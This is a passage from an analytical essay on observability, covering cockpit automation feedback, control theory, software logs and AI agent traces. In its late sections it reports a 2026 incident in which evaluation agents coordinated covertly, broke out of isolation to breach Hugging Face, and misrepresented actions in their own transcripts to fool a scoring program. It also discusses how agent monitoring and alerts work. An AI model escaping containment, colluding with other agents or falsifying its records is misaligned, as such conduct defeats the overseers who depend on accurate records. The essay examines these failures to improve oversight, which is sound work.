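That count can be very misleading. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, wanted to estimate how often pilots miss unexpected events, and planned to include US accident reports. But in nearly all the relevant reports, the pilots had eventually detected the event, and had done so very quickly if it changed how the aircraft handled. The team therefore couldn't use the reports to estimate a miss rate and relied on simulator studies instead.

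In an invented trial, 40 pilots fly with the gauge and 40 with only the wheel. In each group, 36 pilots (90 percent) eventually discover the leak. With the gauge, 26 pilots (65 percent) discover it while the autopilot is still compensating and the aircraft is flying normally, compared with 8 (20 percent) without it. The difference in early detection is the result relevant to observability.

The timing of a pilot's response does not always show what the pilot noticed, since a pilot who responds in the third minute might have spotted a falling fuel reading instead. Researchers can pause the simulator and ask pilots what they noticed, or combine eye tracking with what pilots say aloud. They can also change the annunciations artificially, as in the 747-400 study, but then the annunciation no longer matches what the aircraft is doing, and a sensible pilot who checks it against other instruments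 might decide to ignore it.

The trial also needs flights without a leak, because a display that made pilots suspect trouble all the time would score well on detection but be a nuisance in service. Signal detection theory combines detections and false alarms in a measure called d′, which is the z-score of the detection rate minus the z-score of the false alarm rate. A z-score converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If pilots with one display detect 90 percent of leaks but report a leak on 40 percent of normal flights, d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5. If pilots with another display detect 75 percent and raise false alarms on 5 percent, d′ is 0.67 + 1.64, or about 2.3. The second group misses more leaks but is much better at telling flights with a leak from normal ones.

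### A pilot can be surprised only once

After one unexpected event in a simulator, most people start looking for another. Wickens and colleagues pooled miss rates from 25 simulator studies and separated the first failure in a session (a "black swan") from later ones ("gray swans").

| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first surprise | Missed when it came after another |
|---|---|---|
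| Outside the window, such as an aircraft on the runway | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit, such as a warning light | 41% | 41% |

For events outside the window, averaging over several surprises per pilot would make the display look much better than it is on the first surprise, which is the one that counts. The safest design therefore gives each pilot a single surprise, but this requires many pilots. If a new display halved the 41 percent miss rate for events inside the cockpit, researchers would need nearly 80 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Sarter and Woods's simulator studies had about 20 pilots in all.

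The lower row of the table suggests that earlier surprises make no difference to results for events inside the cockpit. If so, researchers who test cockpit displays can use several surprises per pilot. But the two figures come from different studies with different events, so their agreement could be a coincidence. A cautious team would analyze the first surprise separately and check whether the later ones gave the same result.

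### Three readings of one definition

People can disagree about whether a display is observable even after a well-run trial, because Woods and Sarter describe observability in three ways: as the effort of getting meaning from data; as a relation among data, observer and context; and as the power to reveal the unexpected. A researcher could measure effort by timing people's answers to questions about the display or by asking them to rate their workload, and could study the relation by comparing different people and situations. The critical test is whether the display reveals the unexpected, so the trial must include an event that participants don't expect.

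These measurements can give different verdicts on the same display:

| Display | Effort to get the meaning | Who can use it | Power to reveal the unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear page of plant data that is closed | Low once it is open | Most trained operators | None until someone opens it |
| The printout with the "Wow!" signal | Low for Jerry Ehman, high for most people | A few experts | High for an expert who scans it |
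| A wristband that vibrates when the mode changes | Low for noticing a change, higher for working out its consequences | Any pilot who knows the signal | High for the change itself |

Designers who measured only effort would approve the closed page, while those who measured only the detection of surprises would approve the wristband, and either group could cite Woods and Sarter in support.

The descriptions are compatible if one treats the relation as the general idea and the other two as ways of measuring it. A display is then observable only to certain people, in certain conditions, with respect to certain events. But being easy to read is different from showing people something they did not expect, and a single score for "observability" would hide a trade-off between the two. Researchers would do better to report them separately. If they had to choose one, the critical test, whether a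 display can show people the unexpected, is closer to the problem that led Woods and Sarter to the idea. The pilots in their studies could usually read an annunciation easily once they looked at it, though some did not know what it implied.

The critical test is also ambiguous, because people can look for something without expecting it. A guard watching a fence is looking for intruders but may not expect one tonight. Similarly, a pilot who has been asked to report mode changes is looking for them, even when a change comes without warning. Helping this pilot notice the change is an easier test for a display than alerting a pilot who is thinking about something else.

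### The charge of circularity

A skeptic could say that people call a display unobservable only because someone missed something on it. For example, a researcher might say that a pilot missed a mode change because observability was low. If her only evidence for low observability is the miss itself, her explanation cannot be wrong, and it adds nothing to the fact that the pilot missed the change.

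Researchers have made the same complaint about neighboring ideas. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that concepts such as complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argue that these concepts cannot be falsified and that people readily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, recalls that John Flach warned about circular models of this kind many years earlier. An investigator can easily infer from a mistake that someone lost situation awareness, or their grasp of what was going on, and then use that loss to explain the mistake.

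Some of this applies to observability. Woods and Sarter attribute missed changes largely to weak feedback, and the rarity of accidents to skilled pilots who make up for it. A missed change therefore fits the theory, but so does a caught one, because the pilot may have caught it despite a poor display. To test the theory, someone has to say beforehand which result to expect. People have also extended the concept from cockpits to control rooms, intelligence offices and software agents, often because these settings seem similar.

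Hindsight makes the problem worse. Woods and colleagues point out that it hides how hard the important data was to pick out at the time. It also makes it easy to find fault with a display, since almost any display has some feature that an investigator could blame after an accident, such as small text or an awkward position.

Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do. Observability fits this recommendation better than complacency in one respect, because a researcher using the critical test can record when a pilot reports a leak without guessing how attentive the pilot felt. The cognitive work in observability's definition is harder to defend, because nobody can see it directly.

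Christopher Wickens, who had worked on the 747-400 study, replied to this line of criticism with two co-authors in 2008. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as useful scientific concepts, arguing that researchers can measure them and have studied them in many experiments. They also distinguished situation awareness from performance, so that a person can have one without the other. This answers the charge of circularity for concepts that have their own measurements, but it is a weaker defense of observability, which has a test but no agreed scale for rating a display before anyone uses it.

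### Predicting what people will miss

The researcher could avoid circular reasoning by judging the display from its features and predicting how many people will miss a change on it before looking at the results.

In 2009, Wickens and colleagues tested N-SEEV, a computer model that estimates the chance that a pilot will notice an event. The estimate is based on the event's salience, how much the pilot expects something to happen in that place, the effort of looking there, and the value of what the pilot might learn. They had developed the model on separate data. Its output had a correlation of .73 with miss rates from the simulator studies, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation. The miss rates in all six conditions were within 14 percent of the predicted rate, and four were within 7 percent.

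The result is encouraging but not decisive. The team had some room for judgment when adjusting the model's settings to represent the conditions in the studies, and there were only six conditions. The model also predicts only whether pilots will notice an event, not whether they will understand it. Still, the result shows that researchers can estimate miss rates without waiting for pilots to miss events. Two of the model's four components, expectancy and value, depend on the pilot as well as the display, as one would expect if observability is a relation between the two.

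A similar prediction about the control effort gauge might be that, among equally trained pilots on a busy approach, the share who discover the leak before the aircraft rolls will be at least 20 percentage points higher with the gauge than without it. The researchers would publish this figure before the trial and have people who had not seen the results rate the two displays. If the two groups of pilots then did equally well, the claim that the gauge was more observable would be false for those pilots in that situation. Defenders of the claim could still say that the pilots were unusually skilled, but they would have to predict which pilots would benefit and test that too.

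The most useful predictions would cover several displays. Woods and Sarter recommend displays that show transitions, what will happen next, and patterns. If independent raters scored ten displays on those properties, and the scores failed to predict which displays helped people notice unexpected behavior by the automation, that would be much stronger evidence against the theory than the failure of a single display.

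### Cues a pilot can feel

In the best-known experiments on redesigned feedback, Sarter and her former student Aaron Sklar had pilots wear a small wrist device that vibrated when the automation changed mode, instead of adding anything to the main display. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), they tested 21 flight instructors, who averaged more than 600 hours of flight experience. A third received only visual cues, a third only vibrations, and a third both.

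Pilots with only the visual cues noticed 83 percent of the changes, while pilots in the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one event, the pilots with vibrations responded in about two seconds instead of five, and for most others they were about one second faster.

The group that received only vibrations had no annunciation to read, so they had less data about the mode than a pilot normally does, yet they noticed more mode changes. This is strong evidence that detection depends on the form of a signal as well as on how much information it contains. The result is hard to explain if the only problem with cockpits is a shortage of data.

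Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* reports that the pilots flew a desktop simulator of a computerized aircraft at several levels of difficulty, from letting the autopilot fly to managing the automation themselves. The advantage of vibration was greatest when they were busiest, and even then they detected almost every change. They also followed the flight path as well as pilots without the new cues.

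A vibration can also convey some information about what changed. Sklar and Sarter used the inner wrist for one kind of mode change and the outer wrist for another, and pilots misinterpreted only 7 of 168 changes, about 4 percent. But an airliner's automation has far more than two possible transitions, and using a separate spot on the skin for each would be impractical. A pilot would more likely feel that something had changed and then look at the display to find out what. Even after identifying the change correctly, the pilot still has to work out what the aircraft will do next.

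Helping pilots notice changes they would otherwise miss matters much more than helping them notice changes a few seconds sooner. At the Strasbourg aircraft's rate of descent, noticing a change one second sooner saves 55 feet of altitude, and noticing it three seconds sooner saves 165 feet, which could matter close to the ground.

These results fall short of the critical test because the researchers had asked the pilots to detect mode changes, so the pilots were looking for them even though they could not predict when one would come. This may be why the visual group did as well as 83 percent. Pilots attending to other things on an ordinary flight might miss more of the visual cues, and the wristband would then help them more than it helped the instructors. Or they might feel a buzz during a busy approach and forget what it meant. The experiment cannot show which is more likely.

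The exact percentages are also uncertain because each group had only seven pilots. Sarter and Sklar found that pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using that arm for something else, such as moving the controls, and Sarter thought the aircraft's own vibrations might mask the signal. The crew requests most mode changes, so if a wristband buzzed at every one in service, the buzz would soon become as routine as the trim sound that Woods and Sarter thought excessive.

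### Cues at the edge of vision

Mark Nikolic and Sarter tried peripheral vision instead of touch. They compared the usual annunciation with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected more uncommanded mode changes with either new display than with the usual one. They could also tell two kinds of change apart by color, and misidentified only one of 576 changes.

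That last figure makes the displays look somewhat better than they are, because a pilot cannot misidentify a change he never notices. In Sarter's account, pilots with the peripheral cues still missed many changes, and vibration worked better under high workload. Stress and heavy mental work can narrow a person's useful field of view, although this seems to affect people less when they are used to dividing their attention among several displays, as pilots are.

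A follow-up by Joseph Orr, Nikolic and Sarter found another reason. A new light is easy to notice against a plain, still background, but people detected significantly fewer lights when the background contained moving objects of a similar color. Modern cockpit displays usually have such backgrounds, so a cue that works well on a blank screen may work less well in an aircraft. The finding also limits what designers can conclude from testing a single signal, because each new moving symbol makes every other peripheral cue a little less noticeable.

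Sarter mentions a related problem with presenting cues through different senses. People detect a cue more often and respond faster when it comes through the sense they expect than when it comes through another. If the most important events always caused a vibration, pilots might become less alert to the remaining visual signals.

Catching a person's attention can also disrupt what they are doing. Sarter describes experiments by Daniel McFarlane on four ways of handling interruptions. When a system interrupted people immediately, they dealt with the new task promptly but made more errors on their current one. When they could negotiate when to be interrupted, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked putting off the new task for too long. A pilot can finish a checklist before being told of a mode change that will matter in ten minutes, but needs to know immediately about one that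 has just steepened the descent.

One compromise is an alarm whose signal gets stronger as trouble becomes more likely. Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed such alarms in 1988, with different signals for possible, probable and certain failures. Sarter reports that under high workload these were more effective than ordinary on-off alarms in helping people decide whether to interrupt what they were doing. This gives some experimental support for feedback that escalates gradually, although it depends on estimating the likelihood of failure accurately.

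### Showing more of the automation's reasoning

Designers can also try to help by displaying more information, which is different from highlighting a change. An experiment by Pankok and Kaber (2014) altered a cockpit display of nearby aircraft in both ways. One alteration added text about another aircraft's velocity, which gives pilots more to read. Another made the symbols of high-risk aircraft blink or change color, which directs pilots to aircraft already on the screen.

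Research on "transparency" is mostly about displaying more information. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for how much an automated system reveals about its logic, state and intentions. Transparency in this sense is closer to data availability than to observability, because a designer can increase it by adding a panel, even if the panel doesn't help anyone understand what the automation is doing.

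Vogl and colleagues tested it at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a computer. They had to put out warning lights within five seconds, follow radio instructions addressed to their own callsign, keep a drifting circle on a target, and hold two leaking fuel tanks near a set level. A program estimated their combined workload from these tasks. When the estimate was too high or too low, the program could automate a task or return one to the aviator.

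The team varied two features of this automation. The display was either "transparent", explaining what the automation was doing and why, or "opaque", giving much less detail. Handoffs were either voluntary, where the system suggested automating a task and the aviator decided, or forced, where the system automated the task without the aviator's approval. Every aviator flew all four combinations.

The aviators had a higher workload with the transparent display than with the opaque one, and they were less efficient at handling several tasks and at monitoring. They were also worse at understanding the situation and anticipating what would come next. The researchers had expected the transparent display to reduce workload and improve situation awareness. Transparency alone did not significantly increase the aviators' trust. The effects on workload and awareness were large by the usual conventions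 (η² = .35 and .29, respectively).

The likely reason is that aviators had to take time from tracking a circle and listening for a callsign to read a panel about the automation's reasons. Vogl and colleagues cite reviews and experiments from 2024, including work by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, to support the same concern that the burden of an additional panel may outweigh the understanding it provides.

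Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension more than anything else in the experiment (effect size .58), and they also improved trust. When a system requests permission before taking over a task, the aviator learns of the transition at the moment it matters, in a form that is hard to overlook. The experiment therefore doesn't show that aviators are better off not knowing what their automation is doing. Overall results were best with the opaque display and voluntary handoffs, and worst with the transparent display and forced handoffs, where aviators had plenty of explanation but no say in when control was transferred.

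On this reading, the experiment supports giving people feedback about events rather than standing explanations of the system's reasoning, much as Woods and Sarter would predict. But voluntary handoffs also gave the aviators control, and they may have understood the situation better because they had made the decision themselves. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a third kind of handoff, in which the system announces that it is about to take over but does not wait for permission. If comprehension stayed high, that would mean the notice had helped, while a drop to the level of the forced handoffs would mean the aviators needed to make the decision themselves.

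The study tested one transparent display in a simple simulation, so its results are not enough to reject transparency in general. A better-organized panel might have taken less effort to read. The study measured workload, awareness and trust, and a person can do well on all three and still miss a rare failure. The extra detail might have been worth the effort if the automation had made a strange choice for a reason that only the transparent display showed.

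Vogl and colleagues recommend the opaque display as the default, with more detail in selected phases of flight or when the pilot asks for it. Adding detail in selected phases could work if designers know when pilots will need it. Relying on the pilot to ask is poorly suited to the critical test, because a pilot who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

### Displays that work too well

A display can also make one thing so easy to see that people miss others. Head-up displays project flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the windshield, so pilots can read it while looking outside. They help with most tasks, but in the pooled simulator studies, pilots who used them missed 36 percent of unexpected events outside the window, compared with 27 percent for pilots without them. There was no reliable difference for events inside the cockpit.

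This disadvantage is less certain for the first surprise of a session. Pilots with a head-up display missed 37 percent of these first events, and pilots without one missed 48 percent. The difference was in the opposite direction but was not statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues suspect the comparison was uneven, because several of the studies without a head-up display used another attention-grabbing display, the highway in the sky.

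A highway-in-the-sky display draws the aircraft's planned path as a tunnel or road ahead. It comes about as close as any existing display to what Woods and Sarter want, since a pilot can see at a glance where the aircraft should go next and whether it is drifting away. But it also holds the pilot's gaze, and Wickens and colleagues report that pilots missed hazards more often when compelling three-dimensional displays drew their attention into the cockpit. A researcher who tested only how well pilots followed the path would have judged the display a success and overlooked this problem.

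Trials of new feedback therefore need at least one unexpected event unrelated to the feedback. For a control effort gauge, it might be another aircraft crossing the runway. Sarter's studies included this kind of check. Traffic sometimes appeared, either alone or at the same moment as a mode change, and pilots with the vibrating wristband or the peripheral lights detected it as well as pilots with the standard display.

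## Do logs and traces make a system observable?

The experiments on feedback tested displays that people watched while the automation was working. Software engineers rely at least as much on records they can check afterwards. A log or trace is a time-ordered record of what a system did. A busy server may log thousands of lines a minute. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using other software, leaves a trace of the commands it ran and often of the reasoning behind them.

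Engineers often call a system observable when it keeps good logs and traces, while control theorists use the word for a mathematical property. A system can be observable in both senses even when the people responsible for it do not know what it is doing.

### Computing a hidden state

The term "observable" in control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines, goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with any later inputs, determines its future behavior. The system is observable if someone who knows its equations and inputs can compute the state from its outputs over a finite period.

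Suppose a cart rolls along a track at constant speed, and a sensor measures its position once a second. The state x has two parts, position and velocity, but the output y gives only the position:

x(t+1) = A x(t), with A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

y(t) = C x(t), with C = [1, 0]

The first row of A means that the position changes by the velocity each second, and the second row means that the velocity stays the same. To test for observability, one stacks C on top of CA, which gives the matrix [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank 2. Because the rank equals the number of unknowns, the system is observable. For a system with n state variables, the stack runs from C to CAⁿ⁻¹ and must have rank n.

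The first reading gives the position, and the second gives the position plus the velocity. If the readings are 100 and 103 meters, the cart is moving at 3 meters per second. A sensor that measured only velocity would not be enough to determine the position. C and CA would both be [0, 1], the rank would be 1, and a cart at 100 meters would produce the same readings as a cart at 900 meters with the same velocity.

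The test shows whether the state can be computed from the readings, but not how accurately. If each position reading may be wrong by a meter, a velocity computed from two readings one second apart may be wrong by 2 meters per second. Taking the readings ten seconds apart cuts the possible error to 0.2 meters per second but delays the result. The test also doesn't account for whether anyone sees the readings, so the rank is 2 whether they go to a dial in front of an operator or to a file that nobody opens.

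### Answering new questions about software

Telemetry is the data that a running program sends out about itself. Software engineers usually call a system observable if its telemetry lets them answer questions that nobody had in mind when writing the software. Suppose an online shop is slow for a few customers. If the shop records each request with the customer's country, the app version and the server that handled it, an engineer may discover that the delays affect one version in one country, even if nobody foresaw that combination or built a chart for it.

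Observability requires more than having a lot of data. In a post collected in *The perils of outcome-based analysis*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein says that an effective observability solution helps an operator quickly answer the question "Why is my system behaving this way?" In his view, this takes tools for collecting and searching the data, which are the only part a company can buy, as well as a model of the system and a model of how operators think and perceive.

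The model of a system should connect the system's purpose to its parts. Hochstein's example is software that builds, checks and releases new versions of a program. If it starts the checks but doesn't detect that they have finished, an operator should be able to move from "checks" to the component that runs them, and from there to the code or the database. He takes this idea from Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technicians troubleshoot electronic equipment. He also wants high visual momentum, so that operators don't have to go through too many displays. But he had never seen the makers of observability tools refer to cognitive systems engineering, and he considered it largely unknown in the technology industry.

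Hochstein's definition of observability in software is close to Woods's. The one difference is that Hochstein's is about asking why a system is behaving in a certain way, which a person can do only after noticing the behavior.

### A complete record that informs nobody

Suppose the plant with valve X stores every sensor reading once a second. An engineer with the right equations could compute the state of the whole plant at any moment, so the plant is observable in the control theorist's sense. She could also ask when the flow to reservoir H last fell below target while path A was in use, so it meets the software engineer's definition too. But if the valve closes at two o'clock and the reservoir runs low at three, then for an hour the stored readings contain everything the operator needs, and the operator has no reason to search them.

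Something similar happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They could have worked out that it was still open from other readings, including a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, so its position was observable in something like Kalman's sense. They still took about two hours and 20 minutes to shut off the leak.

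The plant's computer also printed alarms as it registered them. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The printer fell more than two and a half hours behind events, slightly longer than the leak lasted. It also jammed at one point, losing part of the record. An investigator working months later could use a late printout almost as well as a prompt one, but the operators needed to know the reactor's condition at that moment.

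A faster printer would have solved only part of the problem. The operators would still have had a long chronological list, with nothing to show which lines belonged together or which one explained the rest. Woods and colleagues quote a 1983 description of data that was "physically available" but not "operationally effective", and they say most accident reports contain some version of that description.

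### What a record can do that a display cannot

Logs have the large advantage of keeping information that may disappear from a live display within a second, before a person notices it. Investigators could establish how fast the Strasbourg aircraft had been descending because recorders had stored the data. Logs also make people and companies accountable, because outsiders can check what they say happened against the record.

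Woods's own point about context sensitivity also supports keeping full logs. A designer who chooses 20 readings for a display will sometimes leave out the one that matters, whereas keeping a full log postpones the choice until someone knows more. This is a strong reason to record a lot of data, but it leaves the person reading the log to pick out the relevant readings.

A log doesn't alert anyone by itself, but engineers can write a program that reads every line and alerts a person when it finds something wrong. The log then contributes to observability in the cognitive sense, because the alert reaches someone who wasn't looking. How much it contributes depends on how engineers define "wrong", which they have to do beforehand. They may use a known pattern, a threshold or a departure from some model of normal behavior, and each of these can miss an event that is harmful and new.

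### Knowing when and where to look

Without such a program, people have to decide to open a log and choose the right one. Nolan (2023), in *Making your Automation a Better Team Player*, a talk to engineers who run large software systems, gives the example of unattended upgrades. Many computers install software updates automatically, often at nearly the same time on every machine, without central coordination and without notifying the operators. The updates occasionally cause serious failures, and Nolan cites an outage at the monitoring company Datadog in March 2023. Even if each machine records its updates carefully, an operator whose servers are failing has to suspect an update before the record is useful to her.

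Nolan asks for status displays, or uncluttered logs, that show what the automation has done and will do. They should list the steps in order with their settings, estimate the resources each action will use, and let operators suspend or cancel it. The usual log covers only the past. An existing example of showing future steps is Terraform, a program that sets up computing infrastructure from written instructions, which can produce a plan listing its changes before it makes them.

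A list of intended changes can still omit something important. Nolan quotes an engineer at Slack, the workplace messaging company, whose team was switching off a security feature of the system that translates domain names into addresses. The team missed a critical warning because it managed that system through Terraform.

She also quotes a report by Woods on how engineers respond to failures in large software systems. At first the engineers gathered information quickly but were not yet testing particular explanations. They made "sweeping looks across the environment", searching for cues that might suggest one. A search box is poorly suited to this stage because it requires a query, though it becomes much more useful once the engineer has a hypothesis. Unlike a supervisor on an apparently quiet day, these engineers had a reason to open the logs, because they knew that something had gone wrong.

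### Finding the decisive error in an agent's trace

Someone who knows that an AI agent failed and has its complete trace may still struggle to find out why. The most important mistake often comes early. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to prepare a sales report, and at step 12 it opens last year's file instead of this year's. The report will be wrong even if the other 199 steps are faultless. To find the cause, a reader of the trace has to recognize that step 12 was a mistake, although nothing looked abnormal at that point.

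Researchers have tested whether language models can read logs and traces to find what went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande and colleagues tested models on 148 traces in which people had marked the errors. The best model scored 11 percent when it had to give both the type and the location of each error.

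Those scores come from early 2025 models and are a poor guide to what software can do now, because much stronger models have appeared since. The gap between the agent and step results on Who&When is more informative. Knowing which agent was responsible narrows the search, but an engineer needs to know the step to fix the fault. Both benchmarks also start with a trace that contains an error, whereas a supervisor with 1,000 traces first has to work out which ones deserve attention.

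### What OpenAI's records contained in July 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 was a much larger test of records. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, running them as agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had coordinated through an improvised message board on an OpenAI server meant to supply them with software packages.

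OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a separate account the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Neither account analyzes the incident in Woods's terms, but it is an unusually clear example of the difference between availability and observability, because the messages were on OpenAI's own server the whole time.

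OpenAI's report makes it possible to set the signals beside the responses:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using a board in late June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an evaluation and found the board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
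| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server and shut it down; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on internal systems | Responders investigated, and on 20 July found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the breach |

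When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was trying to find out whether it was a victim, even though its own server held the messages its agents had used to coordinate the attack. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach nine days after the breach began, and only after comparing its findings with Hugging Face's evidence.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one have different remedies. On 27 June, the alert worked and the responders correctly identified the message board, but they judged that the run could continue, so a more noticeable alert would have changed little. OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or of why communication between agents mattered.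 People in one part of the company knew, but the information did not reach those who needed it, as had happened with the radar switch before Apollo 11.

The second board is a better example of Woods's distinction. Agents set it up on 8 July, and OpenAI's report mentions no alert about it or response to it until 19 July. The data was available for those 11 days, but apparently nobody looked at it.

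### Seventy thousand messages

The obvious explanation is that there was too much to read. At ten seconds each, 70,000 messages and files take about 194 hours to read, or nearly five working weeks. The main board was active for roughly 125 hours in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. Someone who read without a break for all of those hours would have finished about 45,000 messages and files and had about 69 hours of reading left, a much longer backlog than the printer at Three Mile Island had.

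But nobody needed to read everything to find out about the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 percent of the board's messages and files concerned it. Someone who opened five at random that afternoon would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one about the attack (1 − 0.4⁵), and at ten seconds each, this would have taken less than a minute. On these figures, the number of messages was a smaller obstacle than not knowing the board was worth opening.

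The calculation holds only if the reader would have understood what she found, which is doubtful. Many messages were long strings of capitals and abbreviations joined by underscores, and even the investigators found them hard to interpret without a lot of context. For some time they thought that PHASEONE, a word that often appeared on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

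A chart might have helped more than the messages themselves, if it had shown the right quantity. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning from one of the training runs that had contributed to the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had become much more common as training went on. A supervisor watching a chart of the overall rate would have seen an almost flat line. The records contained evidence of the growing problem, but OpenAI found it only when it asked a new question about them.

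### Reconstructing what the agents did

The records were extremely valuable for investigating what had happened. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had 1.2 million entries from the board, mostly fragments of files, which they reassembled into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with a few thousand more that they could not classify with confidence. They also had around 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct who had organized the work and what the agents were after. They concluded, as they could not have from a count of alerts, that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked rather than to steal answers.

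What a search of transcripts finds depends on what the investigators already know. OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of the steps in the intrusion, a method that finds agents that did what the investigators already knew about. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the board, which was possible only after someone had discovered the board. OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from this search, some of which were also in the first set.

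The transcripts were too long for people to read in full. Many ran to several million tokens, and a token is a word or part of one, averaging about three-quarters of a word. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free.

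The AI agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was itself hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under a misleading description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. As with summaries of alerts, a reader could discover such an omission only by going back to the original.

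Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that no team of people could have done the work in the time available. Their experience is better evidence about current models than the 2025 benchmark scores, although it concerns one model and one exceptionally complicated set of records. Nolan's advice to software engineers would apply here too. She recommends tools that summarize but let people explore all the details, including exact times, without pushing them toward a particular explanation. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

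### When the system can change its own record

Unlike an aircraft with a flight recorder, an agent can try to alter the record of its own actions. Some of the agents in this incident researched how to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read them. The investigators estimate that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one action that the agent had deliberately misrepresented. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

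They found no sign that an agent had succeeded in deleting or editing messages on the board, but they could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator-level access to the system that held the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy. Possible tampering is a problem for all three senses of observability. A control theorist's calculation assumes that the outputs depend on the state in a known way, and an engineer's answers depend on accurate telemetry. The usual precaution is to send records to a separate system that the software under observation can't change.

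### Turning the record into a warning

OpenAI now uses software that examines its agents' recorded reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. Before the incident, it used such monitoring mostly for agents that wrote code inside the company and less for research tests like these. OpenAI says the current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

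If so, the same records would have come much closer to making the agents observable, because the page would have reached people who had no reason to open the board. The claim is plausible, since the agents' reasoning often openly described what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what the incident looked like, and it gives no false alarm rate. Even a low rate matters with this many agents. If 20,000 agents ran in a day and the system wrongly flagged one in 200, people would have 100 false alarms to examine.

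One incident is also a weak basis for judging monitoring in general. Hochstein warns against studying only failures, which he compares to looking for a winning strategy by interviewing lottery winners. Companies rarely publish reports about alerts that worked and led someone to stop a run in time. The incident shows that a detailed record can exist for days without the people responsible for the system knowing what is in it. To find out how often that happens, researchers would also need to know how many problems monitoring caught.

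OpenAI has also changed how staff must respond to alerts. It now expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue. But if false alarms were common, staff would be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. At half an hour each, 100 false alarms a day would take 50 hours of staff time.

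## Do explanations given on request make a system observable?

An explanation on request is an account of a system's reasoning or action that appears only when a user asks for it, perhaps by typing a question or opening a folded panel of an AI agent's reasoning. It helps the user understand why the system acted as it did, which the reader of a stored trace has to work out alone. A good explanation is far easier to follow than a log.

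In the Air Force report, Woods and colleagues write that a display which shows people only what they expect or ask for is "merely making data available". They open the same passage with the statistician John Tukey's remark that a picture has its greatest value when it "forces us to notice what we never expected to see". Taken literally, their sentence means that a system is not observable if it gives information only on request.

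### The argument from suspicion

The sentence comes without a full argument, but the research on automation surprises suggests one:

1. An explanation on request appears only if somebody asks for it.
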